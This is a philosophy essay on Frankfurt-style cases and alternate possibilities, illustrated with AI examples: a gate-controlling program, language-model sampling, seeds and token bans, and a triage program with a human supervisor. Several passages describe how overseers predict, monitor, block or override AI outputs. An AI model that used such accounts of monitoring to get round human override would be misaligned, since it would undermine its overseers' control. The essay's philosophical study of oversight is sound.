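The Cain example escapes Kane's argument only if there is no last moment before noon. A digital program runs in steps, so there is a last step before it makes a random choice. If the choice is still open at that step, the earlier steps don't settle it either, because anything they contributed is already in the program's current state. An overseer who watches the program's steps therefore cannot do what Cain's controller does, and Kane's argument applies in full.

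### Running a copy

A program is deterministic if its code, its stored state and its input together fix its output. An overseer can find out what such a program will do by running a copy of it. Suppose such a program controls a warehouse gate and chooses between holding it shut and opening it. The overseer loads the same code and stored state into a second computer, feeds in the same sensor readings and gets "hold". The program at the gate will also hold the gate shut, unless the copy differs from the original or one of the computers malfunctions.

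The copy has to finish before the original acts, so the overseer must either delay the original or run the copy on faster hardware. A one-second delay is acceptable for a gate but not for a car that has to brake for a cyclist. Any sensor reading that arrives after the copy has run may also change what the car does.

The copy and the gate program give the same output because they share the same code, state and readings, not because the copy causes the program to hold. The copy's output therefore indicates that conditions sufficient for the decision are already in place, as in the deterministic horn. In Jones's case determinism was a supposition about the universe, whereas engineers built the gate program to be deterministic.

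With these readings, the program would have held the gate shut even if nobody had been watching. The override matters for other readings, on which the program would have opened the gate. An incompatibilist will say that the program had no alternative, with or without the overseer. If so, the case can't be used to test whether overseers take away responsibility by taking away alternatives.

### Fischer's reply

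Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, accepts that it would beg the question to assume determinism and declare Jones responsible. He answers the deterministic horn in two steps and postpones the judgment about responsibility until the second.

In Fischer's example, Black wants Jones to vote for the Democrat in an election and has put a chip in his brain. Jones involuntarily raises his left eyebrow if he is going to choose the Democrat and his right if he is going to choose the Republican. Determinism holds, but Fischer makes no assumption about whether determinism by itself removes alternatives. Jones raises his left eyebrow, and Black, who knows that determinism holds, can tell that he doesn't need to intervene. If Jones had raised his right eyebrow, the chip would have made him choose the Democrat. Fischer claims that these facts together leave Jones unable to choose the Republican.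 The only alternative left is raising his right eyebrow, which is involuntary and therefore too slight to make anyone responsible.

Fischer first infers that if Jones is not responsible, the reason is not simply that he lacked alternatives. He then argues separately, against source incompatibilists, that determinism does not threaten responsibility in any other way.

The philosopher Randolph Clarke objected to this step from Black to determinism. Black ensures what Jones does without helping to bring it about, but in a deterministic world the processes that rule out alternatives also produce the action. Fischer (2012), in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, replies that we should distinguish a part of an explanation from a property of it. If Jones voted as he did because of his political views, it may also be true that the causes worked deterministically, but this describes the kind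 of explanation we have and does not add another reason why he voted that way.

Widerker and Goetz (2012), in *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense*, attack the claim that Jones is unable to choose the Republican. The raised left eyebrow and the deterministic link imply that Jones *will* choose the Democrat, but not that his choice is unavoidable. That conclusion would also require the premise that nobody can change the past or the laws of nature, as in the consequence argument. But adding this premise would amount to assuming that determinism removes alternatives, which Fischer promised not to assume. Black's certainty about what Jones will choose does not make the choice unavoidable either.

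This objection also applies to the copy of the gate program. With a perfect prior sign, the overseer knows what the program will do, but that knowledge alone doesn't remove any alternatives.

Cohen, in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, is willing to grant that determinism and Black together entail that Jones cannot choose otherwise, but argues that entailing a fact is not the same as explaining it. Any fact about the Beatles entails that 2 + 2 = 4, because that is true whatever happens, but does not explain it. Cohen then replaces Black with Lisa, who is giving a lecture across town. If determinism removes alternatives, then determinism and Lisa's lecture together also entail that Jones cannot choose otherwise, and the lecture is as irrelevant to Jones's responsibility as Black was. So if Fischer's inference were valid, we could use Lisa's lecture to refute PAP.

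Fischer would have to show that Black helps to explain why Jones lacks alternatives, and Cohen argues that Fischer is not entitled to claim this against an incompatibilist. For someone who thinks that determinism is enough to remove alternatives, it is hard to see what Black adds to the explanation. The gate program seems to me to clearly raise the same difficulty if we read "could have done otherwise" strictly, since the program does the same thing on the same readings with or without an overseer.

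### List's account of alternatives

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that when we ask whether an agent could have done otherwise, we should not hold every detail of the program's state fixed. He thinks, unlike Frankfurt, that free will requires alternatives, but that a system can have them even if its algorithm is deterministic.

List describes an AI system at two levels. The micro-level is the binary operations in the hardware, and the macro-level is what the system represents, aims at and does. Many micro-states can correspond to one macro-state, just as many patterns of firing neurons can correspond to wanting a coffee. Something is possible at the micro-level if it can follow from the system's exact micro-state, whereas at the macro-level it only has to be able to follow from the system's macro-state, which is an easier condition to meet.

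A system can be deterministic at the micro-level and indeterministic at the macro-level. For example, a delivery robot aiming to reach the depot comes to a junction and represents both routes as equally good. Its code breaks the tie by turning left if the clock shows an odd number of milliseconds and right if the number is even. Given the exact clock reading, only one turn is possible. But the robot's macro-state, which consists of its aim and its representation of the routes, is the same for odd and even readings, so it is compatible with either turn.

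List requires more than macro-level openness, since many things look open when described coarsely. The system must also be best explained as an agent that chooses. Such explanations assume that the agent has several options, evaluates them against its goals and picks one on that basis. They also let us answer the questions people usually ask, such as why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction *rather than* stopping. If we need such explanations to make sense of a system, we have to credit it with options.

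List excludes simple devices because we can describe them just as well in mechanical terms. For example, we don't need to say that a thermostat chooses to turn on the heating. He says the same of a chess computer, which we can treat as a rule that takes each position to the next. A predictable system can still qualify, however. List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he could still order wine.

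An incompatibilist will reply that List is addressing a different question. The consequence argument concerns what can happen given the complete state of the world, and ignoring the clock does not give the robot a second possible future. List can answer that "could have done otherwise" is a claim about agents, so we should assess it at the level of explanation where agents appear. The dispute is then about which facts to hold fixed, as it was with Vihvelin's coin.

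A harder problem is that an agent's alternatives may seem to depend on the people explaining it. List allows that we may have to treat a system as an agent if it is too complex for other explanations to be feasible. Suppose engineers later build a tool that predicts everything the system does from a short list of mechanical facts. The system would not have changed, but we would lose our reason for crediting it with alternatives. List answers that a good explanation in terms of choice is evidence of agency, not what makes something an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Agency then does not depend on what engineers know, but our verdict on any complex system is provisional, because a better mechanical explanation could show that it never had alternatives.

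If List is right, a machine that can choose still has alternatives when its operator could override it but doesn't. The operator is not part of the machine's macro-state, so the machine can still choose otherwise, even if the operator would stop it from carrying out the choice. List does not infer from this that the machine is responsible, because he holds that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking.

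### Temperature, seeds and rounding

Many current systems choose partly at random. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, and a sampler turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

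where the sum runs over all the tokens. Dividing by a small T stretches the differences between scores, and dividing by a large T shrinks them. For any two tokens, the odds of the first against the second are exp((z_1 − z_2)/T).

Suppose a language model now controls the warehouse gate and only two tokens matter, "hold" with a score of 2 and "open" with a score of 0. At T = 1, the probability of "hold" is e²/(e² + 1) = 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. The last column of the table assumes that the model faces the same choice 20 times, with independent draws.

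| Temperature | Probability of "hold" | Probability of "open" | Chance of at least one "open" in 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | more than 0.99 |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

A random draw does not by itself put the model on the indeterministic horn of the dilemma. The scores alone do not settle which token comes next, but most software makes the draw with pseudo-random numbers, which a deterministic calculation produces from a starting number called the seed. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7, its sequence always begins 6, 1, 8, 11. Real generators use much larger numbers, and their output passes statistical tests for randomness, but the same seed still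 gives the same sequence.

An overseer who knows the seed can therefore run a copy that draws the same tokens as the original. The prior sign is perfect again, so the deterministic horn of the dilemma applies. An overseer who doesn't know the seed can only give probabilities, but the same horn applies because the seed has already settled the choice, whatever the overseer knows.

Physical randomness is different if the underlying process is undetermined, as quantum measurements are on the standard interpretation. Even then, the choice stays open until the last step only if the system collects a new physical random number for each draw. Some systems use physical noise only to choose a seed, which determines everything that follows. Others could store physical random numbers in advance, and an overseer could read the next one before the model uses it.

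Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still get different answers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If we keep three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server that processes many users' requests together may group its additions differently depending on how many requests arrive at once. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which is higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may diverge.

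This variation is not random in the sense the indeterministic horn requires, since the hardware and the other requests fix the result. But an overseer whose copy has only the model and the prompt may predict the wrong output. To get a perfect prior sign, the overseer must also reproduce how the server grouped its arithmetic.

### Frankfurt cases without a settled choice

Several philosophers have tried to answer the indeterministic horn of the dilemma with cases in which nothing settles the agent's choice in advance, yet the agent has no alternative that matters for moral responsibility.

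Alfred Mele and David Robb constructed a case that does not need a prior sign. Two processes run in the agent at once. One is the agent's own undetermined deliberation. The other would deterministically cause the same decision at the same moment, but it takes effect only if the agent does not make the decision independently. The agent does make it, so the second process has no effect. The backup works whatever the deliberation was going to produce, so Black does not need to predict anything.

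The difficulty arises when the two processes meet, because the backup must respond to what the agent does at that instant, with no delay in which the agent has already failed to decide. An engineer could build something similar for the gate by running a sampler beside a circuit that always gives "hold". But a selector that compares the two can replace "open" only after the sampler has drawn it. The selector is therefore a conditional intervener, which leaves the machine the beginning of an alternative.

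Eleonore Stump's cases use an even later trigger. She treats a decision as a process that takes time, and Black's device reacts when the wrong process begins. A monitor that stops a language model after the first few words of a forbidden instruction works similarly.

David Hunt proposed that something might block every alternative without affecting the actual course of events. In such a blockage case, Jones deliberates and decides as he would have anyway, and no device waits for a sign that it should intervene. Cain does not count blockage cases as genuine Frankfurt cases because they lack a trigger. An incompatibilist may also ask how blocking every alternative differs from determinism.

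Derk Pereboom's Tax Evasion case keeps the trigger but changes what it detects. Joe is deciding whether to claim a tax deduction he knows he is not entitled to. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only if he first became attentive enough to those reasons. He can make himself that attentive, but he might still decide to cheat. A neuroscientist has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would make him decide to cheat if it detected the required level of attention. Joe decides to cheat on his own without ever reaching that level, so the device stays idle.

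The device watches for something that must happen before Joe can decide to be honest, so it does not need to predict his choice. Pereboom concludes that Joe is responsible for a decision that nothing determined, although he had no robust alternative. Joe could have paid more attention to morality, but he did not know about the device, so he had no reason to think that doing so would relieve him of blame for cheating. In a similar story that Widerker and Goetz mention, a person must think about Vienna before he can decide otherwise, and it would be odd to blame him for his decision on the ground that he failed to think about Vienna.

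The case is most open to attack on the point that attending to morality is not like thinking about Vienna. Carlos Moya has argued that an agent's situation can make a seemingly trivial alternative significant. Thinking harder about his moral reasons was arguably the best thing Joe could still do. Patarroyo (2023), in *On Contextual Alternatives*, doubts that Moya's argument succeeds against Frankfurt cases. Fischer is hopeful about cases like Joe's but admits that he has not argued for them in detail, and Widerker and Goetz have both expressed doubts.

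Pereboom's design is also useful to an overseer who cannot predict a random system. Suppose the model can open the gate only by first looking up a code, and a monitor locks the gate whenever the model requests the code. If the model never requests it, the gate stays shut and the monitor does nothing, even though nobody could have predicted the model's random draws. However, the monitor also locks the gate when the model would have looked up the code and then kept the gate shut.

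### Forbidding a token

Engineers can also block an alternative directly by forbidding a token. Before each draw, the software sets the token's score so low that its probability is zero. This resembles Hunt's blockage in that the forbidden token cannot come out whatever the random numbers are. However, it may also change the actual course of events, depending on how the sampler uses those numbers.

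One method adds separate random noise to each option and picks the largest total:

choose the token with the largest z_i/T + g_i

The noise, called Gumbel noise, is g_i = −ln(−ln u_i), where u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the rule chooses each option with exactly the probability given by the temperature formula. With two options, the chance that the noise on "open" exceeds the noise on "hold" by more than 2 is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, which is the probability of "open" at T = 1.

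Here are two draws at that temperature:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers for "hold" and "open" | 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.20 and 0.90 |
| Total for "hold" | 2 + 0.09 = 2.09 | 2 − 0.48 = 1.52 |
| Total for "open" | 0 + 1.03 = 1.03 | 0 + 2.25 = 2.25 |
| Choice without a ban | "hold" | "open" |
| Choice with "open" forbidden | "hold" | "hold" |

In the first draw the ban changes nothing, because "hold" already has the larger total from its own score and noise. This corresponds to a Frankfurt case in which Jones does what Black wants without help. In the second draw the ban replaces "open" with "hold", just as Black would have changed Jones's choice if he had needed to step in.

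A second method uses one random number for all the options. Suppose the model can also write "ask", to consult a supervisor, with a score of 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.67 for "hold", 0.24 for "ask" and 0.09 for "open". The sampler lays these out along a line from 0 to 1, so "hold" covers 0 to 0.67, "ask" covers 0.67 to 0.91, and "open" covers the rest. A random number of 0.70 gives "ask". If we forbid "open", the other two expand to fill the line, and "hold" now covers 0 to 0.73, so the same random number gives "hold".

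The ban has changed the choice even though "open" would not have come out without it. Similarly, an operator's presence can change a machine's route even if the operator never intervenes. If each option has its own noise, banning a losing option cannot change the choice in any run, because the other totals stay the same. Both methods give the same probabilities, so counting outputs over many runs would not show which one a system uses.

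The software could also let the model draw freely and redraw whenever the forbidden token, "open", comes up. The final probabilities are the same as under a ban. But in some runs the sampler draws "open" before the software discards it, so the model has the same kind of alternative as under the selector that replaced "open" after it was drawn.

A ban on one token is usually weaker than Frankfurt's intervener. Forbidding "open" does not force the model to write "hold", since it could still write "ask" or perhaps "unlock". To guarantee "hold", engineers would have to forbid every other token, and the model would then write "hold" regardless of its scores or the random draw. We could still say that in the first draw it would have written "hold" without the ban. But the software applies the ban in every run, whereas Frankfurt's Black plays no part in the actual sequence.

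### Luck and control

A physically random draw gives the model an alternative in the sense that a different output was possible. But PAP concerns what a person *could have done*, and it is doubtful that the possibility of a different output means the model could have done otherwise.

The philosophers McCall and Lowe discuss the doubt using the example of Alice, who must either lie or tell the truth. Suppose her decision were replayed many times from exactly the same starting point, and she lied in about half of the replays. Whether she lies on any one occasion would then seem to be a matter of chance, and she would lack the control over her decision that we expect a free agent to have. Philosophers call this the luck objection, and it is a problem mainly for those who think free choices must be undetermined.

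We can test the objection by replaying the gate model's choice a thousand times at T = 1 with fresh physical noise. The model will write "hold" about 880 times and "open" about 120 times. The prompt and scores are the same every time, so the runs that end in "open" differ from those that end in "hold" only in their noise.

Raising the temperature to 2 makes "open" more than twice as likely, but it leaves the scores unchanged and only makes the output follow them less closely. This would give the model more ability to do otherwise if that ability were just the possibility of a different output. Suppose the prompt now says that a worker is trapped behind the gate, which raises the score for "open" from 0 to 6 while "hold" stays at 2. The model then opens the gate with a probability of 0.98 at T = 1, only 0.88 at T = 2, and every time at T = 0, barring rounding errors. The model can respond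 to the worker's situation because its scores change with the prompt, and the randomness makes that response less reliable.

List's third condition for free will, causal control, gives the same result. A system meets it if its goals and representations make the difference to what it does. This requires that the system would act the same way in similar circumstances given the same goals and representations. At T = 2, the gate model fails to do this in about a quarter of ordinary cases. A random draw can therefore give a system more alternatives while reducing its control over which one it takes.

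The delivery robot at the junction has a similar problem. On List's account it could turn either way, but the clock determines which way it turns, and the clock is unrelated to the robot's aim. This may not matter when the routes are equally good, but it would if one of them led past a school at closing time and the clock still determined the turn.

None of this refutes PAP, because PAP makes alternatives necessary for responsibility, not sufficient. A defender of PAP can require an alternative that the agent could have taken for a reason. A nonzero probability for "open" would then not be enough to show that the gate model could have done otherwise in that sense.

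McCall and Lowe think that the replay argument puts the indeterminism in the wrong place, and they distinguish undetermined events from undetermined processes. The argument fits the gate model because that model's only random event comes after it has computed the scores. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting makes a random draw at every token, and each token affects the scores of those that follow. In one run it may happen to write that it should check the camera, and then it sees the trapped worker and opens the gate. In another it may never mention the camera. The model that opens the gate then has a reason for doing so that it lacked in the other run, and its last step is no longer a matter of luck. But random sampling still led it to check the camera in one run and not in the other.

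## Whether a standby human adds to or takes away control

The idle overseers discussed so far remove a machine's alternatives. A person on standby can also add alternatives, by being ready to help with something the machine could not do alone. The philosopher Neil Levy based an objection to Frankfurt on cases of this kind. If an idle helper can add to an agent's capacities, an idle blocker may be able to take some away, and Jones might then lack something that responsibility requires.

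### Levy's enabler

In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy uses "Frankfurt enabler" for an intervener who is ready to help an agent perform a physical or mental action if a certain signal comes. His best-known example is about a woman called Jillian, and Cova (2014) discusses it at length in *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual*.

Jillian is a good swimmer with a pathological fear of deep water. Walking along a beach, she sees a child drowning. Without help, her panic would prevent a rescue, but she doesn't know how strong her phobia is and thinks she could save the child. Without her knowledge, a kindly neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain. If she decides to try, he will use it to dampen her fear, and she will save the child. Jillian does not try, and the child drowns.

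Levy holds that Jillian is responsible for the death, because with the surgeon standing by she could have prevented it. Without him, any attempt would have failed. She would still deserve blame for not trying, since she expected to succeed, but she would not be responsible for the death. From these two verdicts Levy argues as follows:

1. Jillian is responsible for the child's death if the surgeon is on standby, but not if he is absent.
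2. The surgeon never acts, so his mere readiness makes the difference.
3. The best explanation is that his readiness gives Jillian a capacity that responsibility for the death requires.
4. If an idle intervener can give an agent such a capacity, an idle intervener may also be able to take one away.
5. Frankfurt's verdict on Jones assumes that Black takes away nothing that responsibility requires.
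6. So we are not entitled to that verdict.

A Frankfurt disabler is an intervener whose mere presence takes away a capacity. Levy argues that Frankfurt's followers have no principled reason to count the surgeon as a disabler but not Black, though he does not prove that Black is one. He attributes their confidence to "a mistaken internalist view about the mental", the idea that people's minds and capacities depend only on what is inside their heads.

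Step 3 has drawn the most criticism. Cova reports that Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna deny that Jillian gains the capacity, and that Randolph Clarke accepts that she may gain it but denies that the lesson from omissions, such as not rescuing a child, also applies to actions such as Jones's.

Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, ask which capacity Jillian gains. If there were no surgeon and she walked on and robbed an old woman, she would be responsible for the robbery, so she already has the capacities that responsibility always requires, such as responding to reasons. The surgeon adds only the capacity to save this child, which matters to her responsibility for the child's death. Frankfurt's followers already accept that Black takes away a capacity of this narrower kind, since they hold that Jones could not do otherwise. Levy's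 objection works only if an intervener who never acts can take away a capacity like responding to reasons, and Jillian's case does not show this.

A similar disagreement arises about machines. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems, which is meant to improve control even when nobody intervenes. Such a policy treats an idle human much as Levy treats the surgeon, whereas Frankfurt's reasoning treats an idle intervener as irrelevant. The two views are compatible if they concern different things.

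### A triage program and its supervisor

Suppose a program sorts patients in an emergency department by urgency. Engineers take 100 patient records and add to each a strong reason to move the patient up the queue, such as falling blood pressure. Running alone, the program moves the patient up in 92 cases. The engineers then add a supervisor, a senior nurse who sees each decision and can change it. She corrects seven of the eight misses, so the program and supervisor together get 99 right.

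| Result | What the engineers ran | Whose responsiveness it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 92 of 100 | The program alone | The program's |
| 7 of 8 | The supervisor, on the program's misses | The supervisor's, as a corrector |
| 99 of 100 | Program and supervisor together | The whole triage arrangement's |

The test for guidance control holds fixed the process that produced an act and varies the reasons. If the program moves a patient up and the supervisor does nothing, the program's own calculation produced that decision. Holding the calculation fixed and varying the patient's condition gives 92. The figure reaches 99 only if we include corrections the supervisor would have made to other decisions. Fischer leaves such interventions out when he tests the learner driver's control of the car, and the same rule applies here.

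The figure of 99 is also real, but it measures the program and supervisor together, so it mainly interests the hospital that set up the arrangement. Whittle's *Dispositional Abilities* (2010) discusses a parallel example from the philosopher Alexander Bird, in which a pile of uranium has a fail-safe that lowers boron rods to absorb the radiation if the pile reaches a critical point. The uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but the uranium together with the lowered rods is not. These statements do not conflict, because they attribute dispositions to different things. Likewise, the program alone misses eight cases in 100, and the program with its supervisor misses one.

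Frankfurt's reasoning and the policy can both be right. Frankfurt's reasoning concerns credit for a particular decision, and the supervisor's readiness doesn't explain why the program moved this patient up. The policy concerns how the department would respond across many patients, and there her readiness adds seven cases in 100. It is a mistake to use the figure for one question to answer the other. A vendor who advertised the program as 99 percent responsive would be crediting it with the supervisor's work. A manager who cut her post because she had changed nothing all night, reasoning that idle interveners are irrelevant, would lose the seven cases.

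An idle supervisor can also lower the arrangement's figure. Suppose she has orders to keep urgent places free and would reverse 32 of the program's 92 correct decisions, without correcting any misses. The arrangement then responds in 60 cases out of 100, although the program's own figure is still 92. On a night when no patient's condition worsens, she does nothing, like the helpful supervisor, but the department is still much less responsive than it would be without her. For arrangements, then, Levy is right that if standby people can add control, they can also take it away.

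Levy could object that treating the program as a separate unit begs the question. According to Cova and Naar, he argues against Clarke that philosophers decide what belongs to an agent's mechanism by consulting the judgments about responsibility that the mechanism is supposed to support. This objection is weaker for software. Engineers can run the program without the supervisor, install it in another hospital and measure it there, so their reasons for treating it as a unit don't depend on any view about blame. But these reasons don't show that the program is the right unit for every question about responsibility.

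The engineers tested only cases in which the patient should move up, so a program that moved everyone up would score 100. A full test would also need cases in which nothing should change. The total of 99 is correct only if the supervisor never reverses a correct decision. If she corrected seven misses and wrongly reversed seven good decisions, the total would be 92 again, the same as without her. Her rate of 7 in 8 is based on so few cases that one more miss would reduce it from 88 to 75 percent.

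### On call instead of watching

Now suppose a doctor asleep at home takes the watching supervisor's place. The doctor sees none of the program's decisions and hears from the department only if the program pages. It pages whenever two of a patient's readings conflict, which happens in four of the eight cases it misses, and the doctor always answers and moves the patient up. The arrangement then responds in 96 cases.

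The on-call doctor is a closer match for Levy's surgeon than the watching supervisor is. The surgeon waits for Jillian's decision to attempt the rescue and then helps her carry it out. The doctor likewise waits for the program's page and completes what the page began. The watching supervisor instead replaces the program's decision with her own, as Black would, although with better motives. If a standby human ever gives a capacity to the program itself, it is more likely to be the doctor, whom the program can call. People think similarly about junior doctors, who can handle more cases safely if they know when to phone a colleague.

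Whether the capacity becomes the program's own may depend on how permanent the doctor's presence is. Cova and Naar compare two gifts to Mary, who cannot swim. In the first case, her fairy godmother gives her a potion that would let her swim for an hour if she drank it that day. Mary never drinks it, and they say that she merely had the possibility of swimming. In the second, she always wears a necklace that would let her swim whenever she entered the water. They think we would be more inclined to say that this Mary can swim, even if she never does. Likewise, we may be more inclined to credit the program with the capacity if the hospital fills the doctor's post every night of the year than if a doctor happens to be reachable tonight.

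They concede that an intervener who accompanies an agent for most of her life might change her general capacities, which creates a difficulty for their defence of Frankfurt. They set this possibility aside because Frankfurt's interveners appear for a single occasion, but human overrides of machines are usually permanent. They also have a reply that does not depend on how long the intervener stays. An idle intervener may give an agent a capacity or take one away, but this affects her responsibility for an action only if she needs that capacity to count as performing the action. A voter who votes Republican has still done so even if she could not have voted Democrat. By the same reasoning, the program would still have moved this patient up even if it had a permanent supervisor.

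### Cova's two arguments

Cova's own answer to Levy grants, for the sake of argument, that Black may take away a capacity. He separates two arguments that philosophers draw from Frankfurt's story. Frankfurt's own, the indirect argument, compares Jones with a second Jones who has no Black behind him. It concludes that the first Jones is responsible because the second is, and because an idle Black makes no difference. Levy objects to this last premise. The direct argument doesn't use it, and starts from the judgment that Jones, with Black behind him, is responsible. Cova concludes that if Black has taken away a capacity, responsibility does not require that capacity.

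The direct argument works only if people judge Jones responsible without comparing his case with one in which nobody is controlling him. Cova tested this by giving 200 Americans, recruited online, a story that Miller and Feltz had used in an earlier study. A security guard decides on his own to steal a car at midnight, but if he had not, a device in his brain would have made him decide to at that moment. Cova analysed only the answers of the 179 people who agreed that the guard could not have avoided the theft. Of these, 163, or 91 percent, held the guard responsible. The figure was 94 percent among the 82 who said they had compared the story with one in which nobody was controlling the guard, and 89 percent among the 97 who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Cova asked for reasons, most people wrote that the guard had made a choice or had acted on his own,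 and almost nobody mentioned a comparison.

This is fair evidence that people make the judgment easily, but it does not show that the judgment is sound. Levy answers that judgments about cases rest on hidden assumptions, and that direct judgments may rest on the same internalist prejudice. Cova's survey cannot rule this out, because people may not know what their judgments depend on. But Levy's objection also relies on a judgment about the strange case of Jillian, and Cova points out that Levy cannot distrust the guard's story because it is strange and still trust hers.

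The survey supports the direct argument less well for machines. The thief was a man, and it is doubtful whether a triage program can be responsible for anything. Even if we treat talk of its responsibility as shorthand for that of the people behind it, "he acted on his own" describes the program more naturally when its on-call doctor is asleep than when a nurse reads every decision as it appears. The indirect argument is more useful here, since engineers can run the program with and without supervision and compare the outputs. If they are the same, an idle supervisor makes no difference to the program's own process. The outputs will almost certainly match when the doctor is at home, but a supervisor in the room could affect the program through its inputs, for example if her corrections to one record change how it ranks the next patient.

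Cova also explains Jillian's case without appealing to new capacities. He suggests that what an agent does depends only on what actually happened, but what an agent omits to do depends on what was possible. Jillian therefore omits to save the child if the surgeon is ready, but only omits to try if he is not. Cova is not certain that actions never depend on what was possible, because a killing may count as self-defence only if the killer had no gentler option. But he needs only some Frankfurt cases in which the action does not depend on alternatives.

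The distinction between acts and omissions is useful for the triage program, since leaving a patient in the queue is an omission. Suppose the program detects conflicting readings but, because of a fault in its code, does not page. If a doctor was on call, the fault deprived the patient of a doctor's attention, and the people answerable for the code are answerable for that. If the post was vacant, paging would have achieved nothing. The program's makers can therefore be to blame for more when a doctor is on call, even if the doctor is asleep.

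A standby human can also reduce control. Cova reverses the beach story: Jillian has no phobia and no wish to save the child, but a hostile neuroscientist would have given her a terrible fear of water if she had tried. He judges that she is to blame for not trying but not for the child's death. A supervisor with orders to keep urgent places free has the same effect on the responsibility of the program's makers. If the program wrongly leaves a patient waiting, and she would have reversed the correct decision anyway, the patient would have missed the urgent place even without the program's error. The error is still a defect in the program, but responsibility for the delay shifts towards her and whoever gave the orders. A standby human who does not intervene therefore mostly affects responsibility for what a machine fails to bring about, and has little effect on responsibility for what it does.

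### Masked abilities

Some defenders of PAP deny that Black takes any ability from Jones in the first place. The foam around a packed wineglass masks its fragility, in the sense that the glass is still fragile but cannot show it. Michael Fara argues that obstacles can mask abilities in the same way. Pruss (2013), in *The dispositional account of ability, the Principle of Alternate Possibility and compatibilism*, sums up Fara's analysis in one line:

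A person can do something in certain circumstances if and only if they are disposed to do it when they try in those circumstances.

Jones keeps the disposition to do something else when he tries to, and Black would only prevent it from showing itself. Michael Smith and Kadri Vihvelin defend related views. On all these views Jones could have done otherwise, so Black is not a disabler and the story is not a counterexample to PAP. These philosophers agree with Levy that Frankfurt's argument fails, but for nearly the opposite reason, since Levy grants that Jones loses the ability to do otherwise.

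The idea of masking fits a supervised program well, though it fits the program's faults better than its abilities. The watching supervisor keeps seven of the program's eight misses from doing harm, but the program is just as disposed to make them. If the hospital lends it to a clinic with no supervisor, all eight will reach patients. The on-call doctor masks only the four misses that trigger a page. In the other four, the program is confidently wrong, so no one is paged.

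The faults a supervisor masks may also all be of one kind. Whittle reports Manley and Wasserman's account, on which an object has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of cases. On this account, a sturdy brick need not be fragile just because it has one weak spot where a light blow would shatter it. If all eight misses were patients who could not speak, getting 92 in 100 right would still make the program responsive overall, but it would not be responsive to the condition of those patients.

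Masked abilities are probably not enough to save PAP. Whittle distinguishes global abilities, which people have across a wide range of circumstances, from local abilities to do something in particular circumstances. A singer who freezes whenever her aunt is in the room has the global ability to sing but lacks the local ability to sing in front of her aunt. An obstacle can mask a global ability but not the most specific local ability, because the description of that ability already includes the obstacle. Jones keeps the global ability to do otherwise but may lack the local ability to do so with Black at hand, and Whittle argues that responsibility requires neither.

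Vihvelin's later work deals with part of this problem. According to Franklin's review of her book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, she takes free will to be a bundle of dispositions together with surroundings that contain no obstacles. She thinks Black is not an obstacle until he intervenes. In *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Cohen argues against this using Vihvelin's own distinction between narrow ability, which is the skill itself, and wide ability, which also requires the means and the opportunity. If a gunman at the Grand Canyon orders the swimmer Michael Phelps to swim 200 metres where there is no water, Phelps has only the narrow ability, and nobody could blame him for not swimming. So a defender of PAP has to show that Jones keeps the wide ability.

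Cohen then describes Julie, who stands on a cliff edge opposite an injured camper. The gap is too wide to jump. Black is hundreds of miles away, and Julie knows that if a sign shows she is about to step off towards the camper, he will press a button that makes a bridge appear. She leaves for a concert instead. Cohen thinks she obviously had the wide ability to help, and she had it only because Black would have pressed the button. In a second version, the bridge is already there, and Black would remove it on the same sign. If we count what Black would do in the first version, we must count it in the second, and then his presence takes away Julie's ability to help even though he does nothing. Cohen concludes that Jones also lacks the wide ability to do otherwise.

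This supports Levy's claim that adding and taking away go together, but Cohen does not draw Levy's conclusion. His argument is consistent with the principle that a factor that plays no part in causing an act does not affect responsibility for it. A follower of Frankfurt can therefore accept that an agent gains or loses abilities when an idle intervener arrives or leaves, while its responsibility stays the same. On this view, a triage program can lose the wide ability to send a patient home too early when a reliable supervisor starts her shift, and regain it when she leaves, without any change in the process that produces its decisions.

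Defenders of PAP might reply that "could have done otherwise" has several senses, and that Jones could have done otherwise in the sense that matters. Kaiserman argues in *Alternative possibilities in context* that this reply fails. For the triage program, at least, engineers can avoid the ambiguity by specifying the circumstances. *Abilities to do otherwise* argues that the definition of any ability should include the circumstances, and a figure such as 92 in 100 means little without them.

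### Whether watching belongs to the actual sequence

A supervisor who reads every decision is active all night, so one could say that she was never idle in Frankfurt's sense. Her watching is part of the actual sequence, and the process we should test for responsiveness therefore includes her.

But Black also watches to see what Jones will decide, and Frankfurt still leaves him out because his watching explains nothing about what Jones does. Something can accompany an act without helping to produce it. We can apply Frankfurt's test to the triage decision by taking the supervisor away. In the 92 cases the program gets right, it makes the same decision without her, so she is not part of the mechanism behind it.

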